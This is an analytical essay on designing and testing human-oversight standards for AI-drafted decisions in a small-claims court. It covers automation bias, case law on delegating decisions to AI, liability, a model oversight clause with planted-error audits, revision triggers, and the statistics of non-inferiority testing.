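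An early test would not show the effect, because the first year's reviewers would all have spent their careers deciding claims without AI. They may be better reviewers than their successors. A detection rate of 50% in that year might fall to 30% as they retire, and the court would not find out unless it repeated the test. If wrongful overrides stayed at 5%, this fall would raise the break-even error rate from about 9% to about 14%. The court could slow the decline by having its judges regularly decide some claims without AI.

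## Writing an oversight standard that can be met and checked

A rule that a judge must review every AI draft does not specify what the review has to achieve. A judge who corrects half of the wrong drafts and a judge who signs everything unread both comply. A rule-maker can be more precise by requiring a human to be present, a human to be able to override the system, or the court to show that the human check works.

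### Being present, being able and being effective

Under a presence rule, a judge's signature is enough. Signing 20,000 decisions a year at a minute each takes only about 330 hours, but the judge can comply without reading any of them. King's E-Lab's opinion piece *‘Judement is Turned Backwards and Justice Standeth Afar Off’* says the idea that one person could audit thousands of computer rulings a day is an "administrative fantasy", and predicts that the checking would soon become rubber-stamping.

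Organisations may also have a reason to want human oversight in name only. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that some protections in the EU's data-protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Describing a person as part of the process may therefore help an organisation avoid these protections, even if that person never changes a decision.

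An inspector can detect the most obvious evasion, signing drafts without reviewing them, from system logs that record when a judge opened a draft, whether they looked at the exhibits, and when they signed. A judge who signed forty drafts in twenty minutes almost certainly didn't review them properly. But a long gap between opening and signing doesn't show that the judge reviewed the draft, because they may have left the file open while doing something else.

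Article 14 of the AI Act is mostly about ability, since overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output. Ensuring this ability takes more resources, because the court has to provide training, time and software that makes a draft easy to change. The ability is also hard to verify. Bauer argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that a regulator can see whether an organisation assigned and trained a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer would catch a mistake. Bauer cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, although presumably nothing stopped them from disagreeing with it.

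A court can evade a rule that judges must be able to override AI drafts by making it hard for them to do so. Its judges may have full power to reject a draft but fall behind a target of 80 decisions a day if they stop to write new reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers know they may override, that their training include cases known to be wrong, and that overriding not hurt their careers when they have productivity targets. An inspector can check all of this by reading the training materials and appraisal forms, and by asking a judge to reject a test draft and timing how long the replacement takes. A low number of overrides is weaker evidence of a problem, because the drafts may be good.

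A rule-maker who wants review to reduce errors has to require evidence that it does. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 studies, which found that humans and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in decision tasks but improved in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two also tended to hurt performance where the AI was better than the human, and to help where it was not. A court that buys a better system therefore can't assume that its old form of review is still useful.

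The main drawback of an effectiveness rule is the time judges spend on test cases. A court might evade the rule by planting only obvious errors, such as invented citations that a simple program would catch, or by telling judges the week of the test. If the rule specifies only a detection rate, judges can also pass by rejecting nearly every draft. An inspector should compare the planted errors with those found in live drafts, plant some more without notice, and count how many correct drafts the judges wrongly rejected or changed.

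According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. These conditions help explain why an oversight test failed. Judges who miss an error in five minutes but find it in thirty need more time. If nobody finds it even with the whole file and an afternoon to review it, more training is unlikely to help, and the court needs another safeguard.

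Passing such a test would not give the losing party a person who is accountable for the decision, or satisfy someone who objects to being judged by a machine. A standard meant to address those concerns also has to specify which decisions a judge must make, regardless of the test results.

### Who should do the checking

Article 26 of the Act requires courts to carry out oversight, and Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, finds this task too big for the judges who use the system to do alone. Banks bases this on the responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases that judges would bring to it. One relevant bias is selective adherence, the tendency to follow a system's advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. Banks proposes a different way to involve judges, intended to meet the Act's requirements while protecting judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

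A judge reading one case file can't tell whether last month's update changed the system's results. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes subject experts, who can assess whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Most judges are only subject experts, so the court would also need oversight experts.

*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (*Media Laws*, 2026) proposes dedicated oversight bodies, arguing that judges should not bear sole responsibility for systems they may not fully control. The bodies would combine "human design" with "human review", which suggests that they would help shape a system as well as check its output. In the small-claims court, such a body might approve the system's instructions before launch, decide which points every draft must address,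 and have judges decide samples of claims from scratch. It could also refuse to approve a tool until the court published evidence that the proposed review worked.

A body with that much power might threaten judicial independence. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, warns that if the state develops AI for courts, the executive will usually control the funding. It also insists that the option of using AI must never become an obligation to adopt its proposals. An oversight body could create the same two problems. A justice ministry that appointed its members could press for faster decisions, and a body that knew how often each judge rejected drafts could pressure the judges who rejected the most.

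This objection is mainly about how to set up the body. Appeal courts correct judges all the time without ending their independence, partly because they consist of judges and deal with decisions rather than careers. The judiciary could likewise appoint most of the body's members, and the body could be allowed to suspend the system but not to change a decision. It could publish results for the court as a whole and give each judge's results only to that judge. Keeping individual results private would prevent the court from assigning review to the judges who are best at it, which is a drawback because the bail research suggests that reviewers differ greatly.

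### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

Rule-makers could also stop judges and AI from working on the same task. They often assume that a tool is safer if it assists a judge than if it decides, so they accept weaker evidence of its accuracy. But if judges approve its drafts out of habit, the tool is in effect deciding cases, though nobody has shown that it is good enough to. Openly delegating the decisions would at least have required a legal basis and, probably, stricter testing.

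To avoid this, the court would break judicial work into tasks and give each one entirely to a judge or entirely to AI. After testing, AI could transcribe hearings, anonymise judgments and organise files. Where the judge's and AI's contributions would be hard to separate, as in drafting a judgment, the rule-maker would have to choose one or the other, even if that meant banning the AI tool. In a deposit claim, for example, AI might add up the rent payments and calculate interest, while the judge decided whether the tenant had damaged the carpet and wrote the reasons.

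This approach makes it much clearer who did what, and judges keep practising the skills that matter. But one task can affect another. A summary always leaves things out, so a system that summarises the evidence has some influence over what the judge considers. The court also loses the time it would save by having the system write drafts, which is the main reason it bought the system.

Having judges reach their own view before they see the AI's output would keep some of the benefits of both. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, suggests that a sentencing system might require judges to enter their reasoning before seeing a risk score, and prompt them to reconcile the two if they diverge. Similarly, a small-claims judge could read the file and record a winner and an amount before opening the AI's draft. The draft could not then anchor the judge's initial view,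 and the judge would know to look again if the two differed. The judge would save writing time but little reading time. The court would still have to test the method, because judges might get into the habit of deferring to the draft whenever it differed from their own view.

### Where assistance becomes delegation

The order of work also matters legally. In the South African case *FJL v TGO*, a dispute about two children's school, the father's lawyers found a series of false or muddled citations in the lower court's judgment before the case reached an appeal court. One case, cited five times, did not exist. On appeal, Wright (2026) upheld the order with another judge's agreement and declined to discuss AI.

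Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result in a separate opinion, calling AI the most plausible explanation for the invented case but not finding that the acting judge had used it. If the evidence had shown that "the true decision maker was a machine", Opperman would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide the dispute. Opperman accepted AI for research, summaries and drafting support if the judge verifies the output and stays responsible, so a judge can use an AI draft without delegating the decision.

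*The right to a human judge*, an analysis by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, notes that Opperman's remark is not binding. The firm would regard a judgment as machine-made if the judge relied so heavily on AI that the real consideration took place "somewhere other than in a judicial mind". South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal applied a similar test in an arbitration case. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls working as the arbitrator's assistant and preparing the first draft of the award after the arbitrator had explained how to decide the dispute. The losing company complained of delegation. The court asked whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues, and rejected the complaint.

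Milo's draft recorded a view that the arbitrator already held. In the small-claims court, the judge receives the draft before forming a view, and nobody can tell from the signed decision whether the judge formed one at all. Webber Wentzel considers machine adjudication almost impossible to prove, because judges' deliberations are confidential and South African courts presume that judges keep their oath. In FJL v TGO, the invented citation raised the suspicion of machine adjudication. Better AI will leave fewer such clues, so delegation will become harder to detect.

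Disclosing AI use would help others check a judge's oversight. December 2025 guidelines from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice give parties a right to know which elements of a decision generative AI assisted with. A draft South African policy would reportedly make judges name the tool and its contribution. Webber Wentzel knows of no binding rule that requires this. A log showing that the judge recorded a result before opening the AI draft would be better evidence of oversight than a statement that "AI assisted with this decision," which would not reveal much.

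Courts also differ on what should happen to a decision tainted by invented AI material. Opperman quotes a July 2026 ruling in which India's Supreme Court held that a decision containing even "an iota" of such material is no decision at all, whether or not the material affected the outcome. That rule is simple and probably a strong deterrent, but it can force parties to start again because of a citation that made no difference. The court in Opperman instead reconsidered the children's case using real law, reached the same result, and referred the acting judge's conduct to the body that disciplines lawyers.

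Suing the judge is unlikely to work, at least in the United States. In Phillips v. Parlade, a litigant alleged that a state judge had relied wholly on AI, and argued that the ruling was therefore not a judicial act and the judge had no immunity. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, reports that a federal court in Nevada dismissed the case on 12 August. The court reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and that the litigant had not shown a clear absence of jurisdiction. Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the allegation that the judge used AI at all.

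The court did not hold that judges may delegate decisions to AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports Volokh's point that litigants can still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint. Phillips and Opperman's opinion are compatible, because a ruling can count as a judicial act and so protect the judge from damages, yet still deny the parties a proper hearing. Since damages will rarely be available, an oversight standard needs its own remedy.

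### Blame for errors that nobody could catch

A standard also has to settle who is responsible when a judge follows it and still misses an error. Htin's example is the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The system had not classified the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was watching a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin argues that attention fades when errors are rare, so people are likely to fail under a law that relies on constant vigilance.

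Htin analyses the problem with the Learned Hand formula, which US courts often use to decide whether someone was negligent. A person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, $B$, is less than the probability of harm, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

If an AI system detects patterns that no human can see, the burden of checking its output is effectively infinite, so failing to check it is not negligent. Htin would therefore place duties on the organisations involved. Deployers would have to design a workable role for the human and train people on the system's failures. Developers would have to show that the system was robust, and both would have to monitor it in use.

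Suppose the system in the small-claims court misreads a common lease term, and the error becomes apparent only across hundreds of claims. The judges who signed those decisions should answer for reading the file and exercising their own judgment, not for missing the pattern. The court should answer for giving them enough time, and the supplier for defects and unannounced updates. Judges rarely pay damages, but they can face discipline and public criticism, and the threat of either could distort their review. Punishing only missed errors would give judges a reason to change too many drafts, while punishing only bad overrides would give them a reason to sign every draft unchanged.

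In Bauer's model of liability through contracts, the "penalty" is a sum that a company selling human backup for AI promises to pay if the work fails, not a fine on a reviewer. Clients can't see whether the company's reviewers are still capable, but a company with poor reviewers would find a large promise too expensive to make. Clients can therefore use the promise to identify companies with capable reviewers, provided that courts will enforce it.

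For the client to recover its loss on average, the promised sum has to be larger when failures are hard to prove. Let $m$ be the promised sum divided by the client's loss. Then

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\theta_0(1-\xi\kappa)}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the basic chance of proving a failure, $\xi$ is the extent to which the AI and the tool used to verify its work rely on the same underlying model, and $\kappa$ is the share of errors that AI models have in common. If a client can prove half of all failures and the two tools share no model, the company has to promise twice the loss. If they use the same model and 40% of errors are common, the chance of proof falls to 0.3 and the promise has to be about 3.3 times the loss. The company must also have enough money to keep its promise.

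Courts may refuse to enforce a promise to pay far more than the loss. Since a 2015 ruling, English courts have asked whether the promised sum is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest. Keeping capable human reviewers might count as such an interest, but clients will pay for the reviewers only if they can tell good companies from bad, which depends on courts enforcing large promises. Bauer proves that this circular dependence always has a stable outcome in which courts enforce only compensation for the loss. Under some conditions, a second stable outcome exists in which they enforce larger sums. In Bauer's calibration for England, the tipping point is 1.77 times the loss. If insurers withdrew cover for long enough to push expectations below that point, restoring cover would not bring the larger promises back.

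The danger in the model is therefore that enforceable sums will be too low to show whether oversight works, rather than so high that reviewers panic. Computer-checked proofs support the model's core logic, but Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, based its numbers on legal sources and assumptions rather than data. Bauer also knows of no court that has recognised the interest in question. The lesson for a court is that making failures easier to prove reduces the need for large penalties. Regular tests would do that, and the court could tie part of the supplier's fee to the results.

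### A model clause

Suppose that, of the small-claims court's 20,000 claims each year, 12,000 are undisputed and 8,000 are contested. The clause below still requires a judge to approve every decision, but it separates the duties that depend on AI's performance from those that do not.

> (1) Judges review AI drafts to correct errors before a decision binds the parties, and so that a judge answers for every contested decision. (2) However accurate the system becomes, a judge decides any contested claim in which a party asks for a judge, and any claim in which a person could lose their home. Judges also set the court's policy on amounts that the law leaves to discretion. (3) A judge approves every other decision. In all contested claims, the judge reads the file and records a result, including any amount, before opening the draft. The court allows at least 30 minutes for a contested claim and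 5 for an undisputed one. A judge may reject any draft, and nobody may count this against the judge. (4) Each year, the audit body adds at least 400 closed contested files to the judges' ordinary work and plants an error in half of the drafts. Together, the judges must correct at least 70% of the planted errors. In a sample of live drafts whose result they changed, most changes must be improvements. If the judges miss either target, the court stops using drafts for contested claims until they pass a new test. (5) The audit body has a majority of judges and is independent of the supplier and the justice ministry. Each quarter, it has judges decide a random sample of claims afresh and publishes the results by type of claim and party. It may suspend the system, but may not alter a decision or discuss a pending claim with the judge. (6) The court tells the parties what the system contributed.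 Within 28 days of learning of a decision, a party may ask another judge to decide the claim afresh, without the draft, if the first judge did not follow rule 3 or the decision contains an error that could have changed the result. If the audit finds a repeated error, the court contacts everyone affected and offers them the same remedy.

The 70% target is based on how many errors the court will tolerate. If the AI is wrong in a share $e$ of drafts and the court will tolerate uncorrected errors in a share $t$ of decisions, judges have to catch at least $1 - t/e$ of the errors. Suppose that 3% of contested drafts are wrong, or 240 a year, and the court will tolerate 1%, or 80. Judges then have to catch two-thirds of the errors, so a 70% target leaves a small margin. If 20% of drafts were wrong, they would have to catch 95% of the errors, which is probably unrealistic, so the court should not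 use the system. If only 1% were wrong, the court could stay within its tolerance without catching any errors, and evidence like that should prompt it to reconsider the clause.

Paragraph 4 also requires most changes to be improvements, because judges could meet the detection rate and still increase the number of wrong decisions. At a 70% detection rate, they would correct 168 of the 240 wrong drafts. If they also spoiled more than 168 of the 7,760 correct ones, or about 2.2%, review would add more errors than it removed, as the break-even formula implies. The panel that assesses the changes should see the draft's result and the judge's without knowing which is which.

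Because the errors are planted, the clause requires only 400 test files. To find 200 naturally wrong drafts at an error rate of 3%, the court would have to decide about 6,700 claims afresh. If the judges corrected exactly 140 of the 200 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 63% and 76%. When the files are mixed into the year's contested claims, only about 2.4% of all the drafts contain a planted error, so the test does not make errors seem unusually common. The judges should know that tests take place but not which files are tests. The files should come from another court, with new names and dates, and the software must prevent a test decision from reaching anyone.

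The audit body can plant only errors that someone has thought of, so judges may get good at finding those while missing new ones. The body should therefore replace the planted errors every year, using fresh examples from the quarterly audit.

Review under the clause would take 4,000 hours for contested claims and 1,000 for undisputed ones. The test files would add 200 hours, a yearly audit sample of 1,000 claims about 500, and a check of 200 changed drafts another 100. The total is 5,800 hours, or the working time of about three and a half judges, compared with two for a uniform ten-minute review. If the court can't spare this much time, it should use AI drafts for fewer claims rather than keep the rule and skip the checks.

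### The clause in three cases

In an undisputed case, a builder claims €900 for an unpaid invoice and the customer does not reply. The system checks the form, calculates interest and drafts a payment order, which a judge reviews in five minutes. The judge might notice a wrong name or sum, but a simple program could catch many of those errors too. A more serious problem is that the builder may have given an old address, so the customer never heard about the claim. Neither a judge nor a better AI system could detect this from the file. The customer must rely instead on the remedy in paragraph 6, which protects them only if the 28 days start when they learn of the order and failure to notify them counts as an error.

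The 1,000 hours spent approving undisputed orders therefore achieve rather little. The court could probably replace these approvals with automatic checks, audits and easy access to a judge. But orders would then bind people without a judge's approval, which would be AI adjudication. The court would therefore need legal authority for the change and should try it on a small scale first.

The clause is more useful in a contested claim. Suppose a tenant wants a €600 deposit back and the landlord blames the tenant for a damaged carpet. The system's draft deducts €240 and does not mention the tenant's photographs. The judge reads the file, including the photographs, and records a deduction of €160 before opening the draft. After noticing the difference, the judge keeps the lower figure because the draft leaves out the photographs.

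A hurried judge could still evade the clause by recording a token figure and then adopting the draft's. Signs of this would be visible in the log, such as results entered within seconds of opening the file or a judge always switching to the draft's amount. The parties could also help check the AI's work. Milo describes an AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association introduced in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes without witnesses. The system summarises the submissions, the parties check the summary, and the system then drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review and finalise. If the small-claims court let parties check the summary in this way, the tenant could point out the missing photographs before any judge saw the draft.

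The clause has limits in criminal sentencing. The audit body could plant legal errors, such as a sentence above the maximum or a conviction that belonged to someone else. It could not plant an error in the choice between 18 and 24 months if both were lawful, so judges could score 100% even if the system was making all their sentences longer. A remedy after 28 days is also of little use to someone already in prison, and the reasons for having a human judge that do not depend on accuracy are strongest when the state takes away a person's liberty.

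Adding "or their liberty" to paragraph 2 would reserve the decision to a judge, but the judge would still see a draft with a proposed sentence in it. Dividing the tasks works better. The judge should hear the defendant, choose the sentence and write the reasons before an AI system is involved. The AI system should then check the result for legal and arithmetical mistakes, without proposing a different sentence.

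## Deciding what evidence should reopen the standard

The 70% target in the model clause assumes that 3% of contested drafts are wrong, so the clause needs triggers in case that share changes. A trigger is evidence or an event, specified in advance, that requires the rule-maker to reconsider the standard.

### Why fix triggers before the results arrive

People who already know a result can usually find a reason to accept or dismiss it. Suppose an audit shows that the small-claims court's error rate rose by 1.5 percentage points after judges stopped reading some drafts. An administrator with a backlog will call the rise small, and a tenants' group will call it serious. If they had agreed beforehand on how large a rise was acceptable, they could still dispute the audit's quality but not what its result meant.

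A fixed trigger also gives people a reason to collect evidence. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) points out that hardly anyone has an incentive to study a rule that everyone treats as permanent. In planned adaptation, a regulator commits in advance to re-evaluating a policy and works to produce new evidence for the re-evaluation. Of 32 US initiatives for revising rules, only five did both. Six others were promises of regular reviews, but McCray and colleagues could not confirm that the reviews ever happened.

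All five successful programmes separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided whether to change the rule. In the small-claims court, the audit body could measure error rates and announce that a trigger had been met, but the rule-maker decided how to respond.

A trigger that reopens the rule is safer than one that changes it automatically, except when the court needs to suspend a faulty system quickly. An automatic change would take effect before anyone had checked whether the measurement behind it was sound. Hurwitz and Manne (2023) also warn that regulations which change in response to uncertain future events could raise due process concerns.

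A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) also describes conditional sunsets, under which a law lapses unless an evaluation shows that it works. The outcome when nobody acts matters most. If the duty to review every draft had a sunset clause, a deadlocked legislature would end human review without voting to. A rule-maker who is unsure about a lighter standard should therefore put the sunset clause on the exemption from that duty, so that deadlock would restore review.

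An expiry date does not guarantee a serious evaluation. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that most of the temporary laws studied in Israel's parliament expired, but the findings cast doubt on the supposed link between temporary laws and policy experiments. Underhill and Ayres cite a survey that found twelve US states had abandoned sunset reviews because of their cost, lobbying and other problems. Philip Norton argues in a foreword to Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) that a renewable sunset clause should come with a set process for checking whether the law had its intended effect.

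### What different triggers catch and miss

A review date catches slow changes that no single event would reveal, such as judges losing practice. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener write in *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021) that US agencies conduct periodic reviews inconsistently, but are more likely to do them when a statute requires them "every five years" rather than "periodically". The US Environmental Protection Agency has missed its five-year deadlines for reviewing air-quality standards and began several reviews only after lawsuits. Even so, McCray and colleagues report that the reviews led the agency to tighten some standards and relax others.

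Statutes rarely give a reason for the review interval they set. Bennear and Wiener argue that reviews should be more frequent where circumstances change quickly and less frequent where reviews are costly. Five years is too long for a court whose supplier may replace the model several times a year, and even an annual review would miss problems that arose and did damage between reviews. A court can also meet a fixed deadline by rushing out a thin report, and a supplier can delay a risky update until the review is over.

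Incidents can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure. The US National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, and it also studies near misses. A 1975 law made the board independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In court, a near miss is a serious error that a judge corrects before signing, and courts should record these as well as the errors that reach the parties.

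But a wrongly decided deposit claim is much harder to notice than a plane crash. The reporting of drug side effects is a closer comparison. McCray and colleagues explain that a busy doctor must suspect the drug, doubt their own choice of treatment and then take the trouble to file a report. A tenant, similarly, would have to realise that the draft had left out the photographs. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance that advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. A court can also hide incidents by blaming the judge who signed the draft, and opponents of AI can make one shocking case look typical.

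A measured error rate shows whether the system is getting better or worse, but only for the errors that auditors count. If they count only cases where the wrong side won, a supplier could improve its score by having the system split the disputed amount between the parties in every close deposit claim. The system would seldom pick the wrong winner but would often award the wrong amount. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* guards against a similar problem by requiring manufacturers to report when an engine kept running without producing the desired thrust, as well as when one shut down.

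The right measure can also change. US rules on airborne particles first targeted visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness. A court that starts by counting invented citations may later need to count omitted evidence instead.

A court can require a retest whenever the model version changes, before the new version harms anyone. This rule misses changes in the cases or the judges, and a supplier can evade it by calling a new model "maintenance". To prevent that evasion, the court should define a new version by its effects. It could run the same 500 old case files through the system after every update and require a full test if the winning party changed in more than five of them. The court should also count greater autonomy as a change, even if the software stays the same. If judges who used to spend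 30 minutes on a contested draft now spend five, the system has become more autonomous in practice, even though a judge still signs every decision.

Wider use matters because even a low error rate can harm many people. Defense Daily calculates that with one engine shutdown per 100,000 engine-hours, 1,000 long flights a day by two-engine aircraft would still produce roughly one shutdown a week. An AI system that makes a serious error in 1% of cases would affect two people in a pilot of 200 claims and 200 people in a year of 20,000. A rule that reopens the standard when use expands would catch growth in the number or types of claims, but would miss a decline in performance if use stayed the same. A court could evade the rule by calling each expansion a separate pilot, so it should count all uses of the system together.

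### Loosening and tightening

Aviation offers an example of a safety rule that regulators loosened as technology improved. US rules used to keep two-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, a limit based on engine reliability when the rules first appeared. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, then up to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988 for aircraft and airlines that met its conditions.

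Before the FAA approves an aircraft model for flights far from an airport, all aircraft with the same combination of model and engine must usually have run for a total of at least 250,000 engine-hours. The FAA generally requires no more than 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, 0.02 for flights up to 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that, and it can withdraw an approval if reliability falls. A manufacturer can get a new model approved with less experience, or none, by doing much more testing. When an AI system is updated, a court could similarly accept some evidence from the previous version but still require tests of the new one.

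The trigger for tightening a requirement is separate from the one for loosening it. Under the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, an airline must carry out a comprehensive review if its fleet's shutdown rate exceeds 0.05 for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, or 0.03 for the next category. The 0.03 limit is higher than the 0.02 required for approval up to 180 minutes. A court should leave a similar gap between its loosening and tightening thresholds so that chance variation doesn't keep switching the rule back and forth.

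Although engines had become more reliable, in 2007 the FAA also extended most of its requirements for long flights to some passenger aircraft with three or four engines, which had faced few such rules. It was concerned about risks other than engine failure, such as running out of fuel on a long diversion.

Better AI can justify less of one check and more of another. If the small-claims system stops inventing citations, judges no longer need to look up every case. But if its remaining errors are subtle misreadings of leases, the court may need specialists to review a sample of tenancy decisions. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that the risk of failed oversight grows with AI's capability, because reviewers lose practice. The claims that judges decide without AI to keep in practice can also serve as a test of their skill. If their results got worse, that would trigger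 tighter oversight requirements, even if the AI had improved.

### Who should have to prove what

There is a good case for placing a heavier burden of proof on those who want to loosen the rule. The court and its supplier hold most of the data and benefit from the time saved, while litigants suffer the extra errors. Some mistakes are also hard to undo. A tenant may lose their home before the error is found, and a court that has moved its judges to other work cannot quickly restore full review.

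However, human review isn't always the safe option. In the earlier example with the newer AI model, it increased wrong decisions from 400 to 1,180 a year. Requiring strong evidence to loosen the review requirement would have made a harmful rule harder to change, even though nobody may have required evidence to adopt it.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that oversight rules create a false sense of security, and that officials who would not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. The paper criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court for allowing judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It argues that if the court would not allow the score without oversight, there was little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

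A court that uses AI should have to show that its present arrangement works, including the human review. If it can, anyone proposing a lighter standard should have to show that the change will not do unacceptable harm. This burden should be heaviest where mistakes are hardest to reverse, so relaxing review of eviction claims should require stronger evidence than relaxing review of undisputed invoices that can easily be taken to a judge. But if the judges' review has been tested and failed, the court should not favor keeping it over replacing it.

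Tightening the standard should need less evidence at first, because waiting for proof would expose more people to the suspected fault. A credible sign of trouble should be enough to suspend the system for, say, 90 days. But the suspension should then end unless the audit body confirms the problem, so that false alarms don't lead to permanent checks, which have their own drawbacks, such as longer waits.

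### How many cases the evidence takes

A court that wants to loosen its rule usually hopes to save time, not to reduce errors. It therefore needs a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Suppose 10% of decisions are wrong under full review, and the court will accept a lighter standard if it adds no more than 2 percentage points. If the true error rates are the same, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

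$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}780$$

where $p$ is the error rate and $m$ is the margin. The value 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% test. If the lighter standard really added 2 points, the court would have only a 5% chance of wrongly approving it. The value 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, so if the two standards were equally good, the court would have an 80% chance of showing that the lighter one was acceptable. It would still fail to show this one time in five.

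The two groups contain about 5,560 cases, over a quarter of the court's yearly caseload. If the test covered only contested claims, it would use about 70% of the 8,000 the court hears each year. Grading each decision for half an hour would take 2,780 hours, more than one and a half judges work in a year. If full review produced 278 wrong decisions, the lighter standard would pass only if it produced 296 or fewer, because chance alone could account for most of the difference the limit allows.

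A wider margin greatly reduces the number of cases the test needs. With the same settings and a margin of 5 points, the statistical program *artbin*, which uses a slightly different method, gives 457 cases per group. With a margin of 1 point, the formula gives about 11,100 per group, so the test would need more cases than the court receives in a year.

The margin should depend on how much harm is acceptable, not on how much testing the court can do. Two percentage points across 20,000 claims a year means 400 more wrong decisions. *Superiority and non-inferiority* suggests that medical researchers ask expert clinicians and patients what difference would matter, and a court could ask judges and litigants. In *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, the typical margin for trials comparing proportions was 8 percentage points, or 20% of the comparison group's rate. Two points on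 a 10% error rate is also 20%, so this margin is strict in percentage points but typical as a share of the error rate.

The court should also decide what to do if the starting error rate differs from what it expected, as *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* recommends. If only 3% of decisions were wrong under full review, a margin of 2 percentage points would allow errors to rise by two-thirds. Keeping the margin at 20% of the starting rate would allow a rise of only 0.6 points, but the test would then need about 10,000 cases per group, the whole year's caseload.

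*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish breast screening trial that used this method to test a lighter human check. In one group, AI helped radiologists find cancers and chose which scans needed two radiologists instead of one. The researchers had decided to accept up to a 20% higher rate of cancers appearing between screenings. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, just inside the margin. The trial involved almost 106,000 women, partly because fewer than 2 in 1,000 developed such a cancer.

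#### When no serious errors turn up

If a court checks 300 cases and finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, or 200 serious errors a year in this court. A system that made a serious error in one of every 100 cases would have about a 5% chance of making none in 300. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the court would need 3,000 cases without a serious error.

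*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thorough the search for harm was. If graders notice only half of all serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 2% after 300 apparently clean cases. This upper limit is also higher for smaller groups of cases. If only 60 of the cases were tenancy claims, the serious error rate for those could be as high as about 5%, even if graders caught every serious error.

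#### Why an alarm needs fewer cases

The court can detect a serious decline with a few hundred cases, although it would need thousands to justify a lighter standard, because an alarm only has to trigger an investigation. Suppose the audit body checks 250 drafts each quarter and normally finds that 3% are wrong, or between seven and eight. If it investigates whenever it finds 12 or more, it will have a false alarm about once every three years. If the error rate doubles to 6%, there is an 82% chance that it will investigate in the first quarter.

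### How a good result can mislead

A lighter standard can pass a test because too many of the test cases were easy. Suppose it raises the error rate in contested claims by 5 percentage points and has no effect on undisputed ones. If only 10% of the test cases are contested, the overall error rate rises by 0.5 points. In the court's real caseload, where 40% are contested, it rises by 2 points. The audit body should choose cases at random and report contested claims separately. It should also count cases that judges removed from the lighter process for looking difficult, or the court could improve its results by removing every hard case.

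Graders who know which decisions used AI can also distort the result. Suppose one decision in 20 is a borderline case that a strict grader would mark as wrong. A grader who wants the AI to succeed might forgive half of those in the AI group, lowering its measured error rate by 2.5 percentage points, more than the margin. A hostile grader could do the reverse. The audit body should put all decisions into the same format and remove any mention of AI. It should then ask graders to guess which decisions used AI. If they usually guess correctly, they may still be biased.

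Careless grading can make a harmful change look safe even if the grader has no bias. If graders miss half the errors in both groups, a real increase of 4 points in the error rate will look like 2. The groups will also look too similar if judges assigned to the lighter standard keep reading every draft carefully because they know about the test.

An overall error rate can hide harm to one group. Suppose tenancy claims make up 10% of cases and their error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, while the rate for all other claims falls from 10% to 9.5%. The overall rate rises only to 10.55%, which would pass the test. The court therefore needs a separate limit for tenancy claims, but a sample of 2,780 cases would contain only about 278 of them. With so few, the court could reliably rule out an increase of about 6 percentage points but not one of 2. It should include extra tenancy claims in the test or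 keep full review for them.
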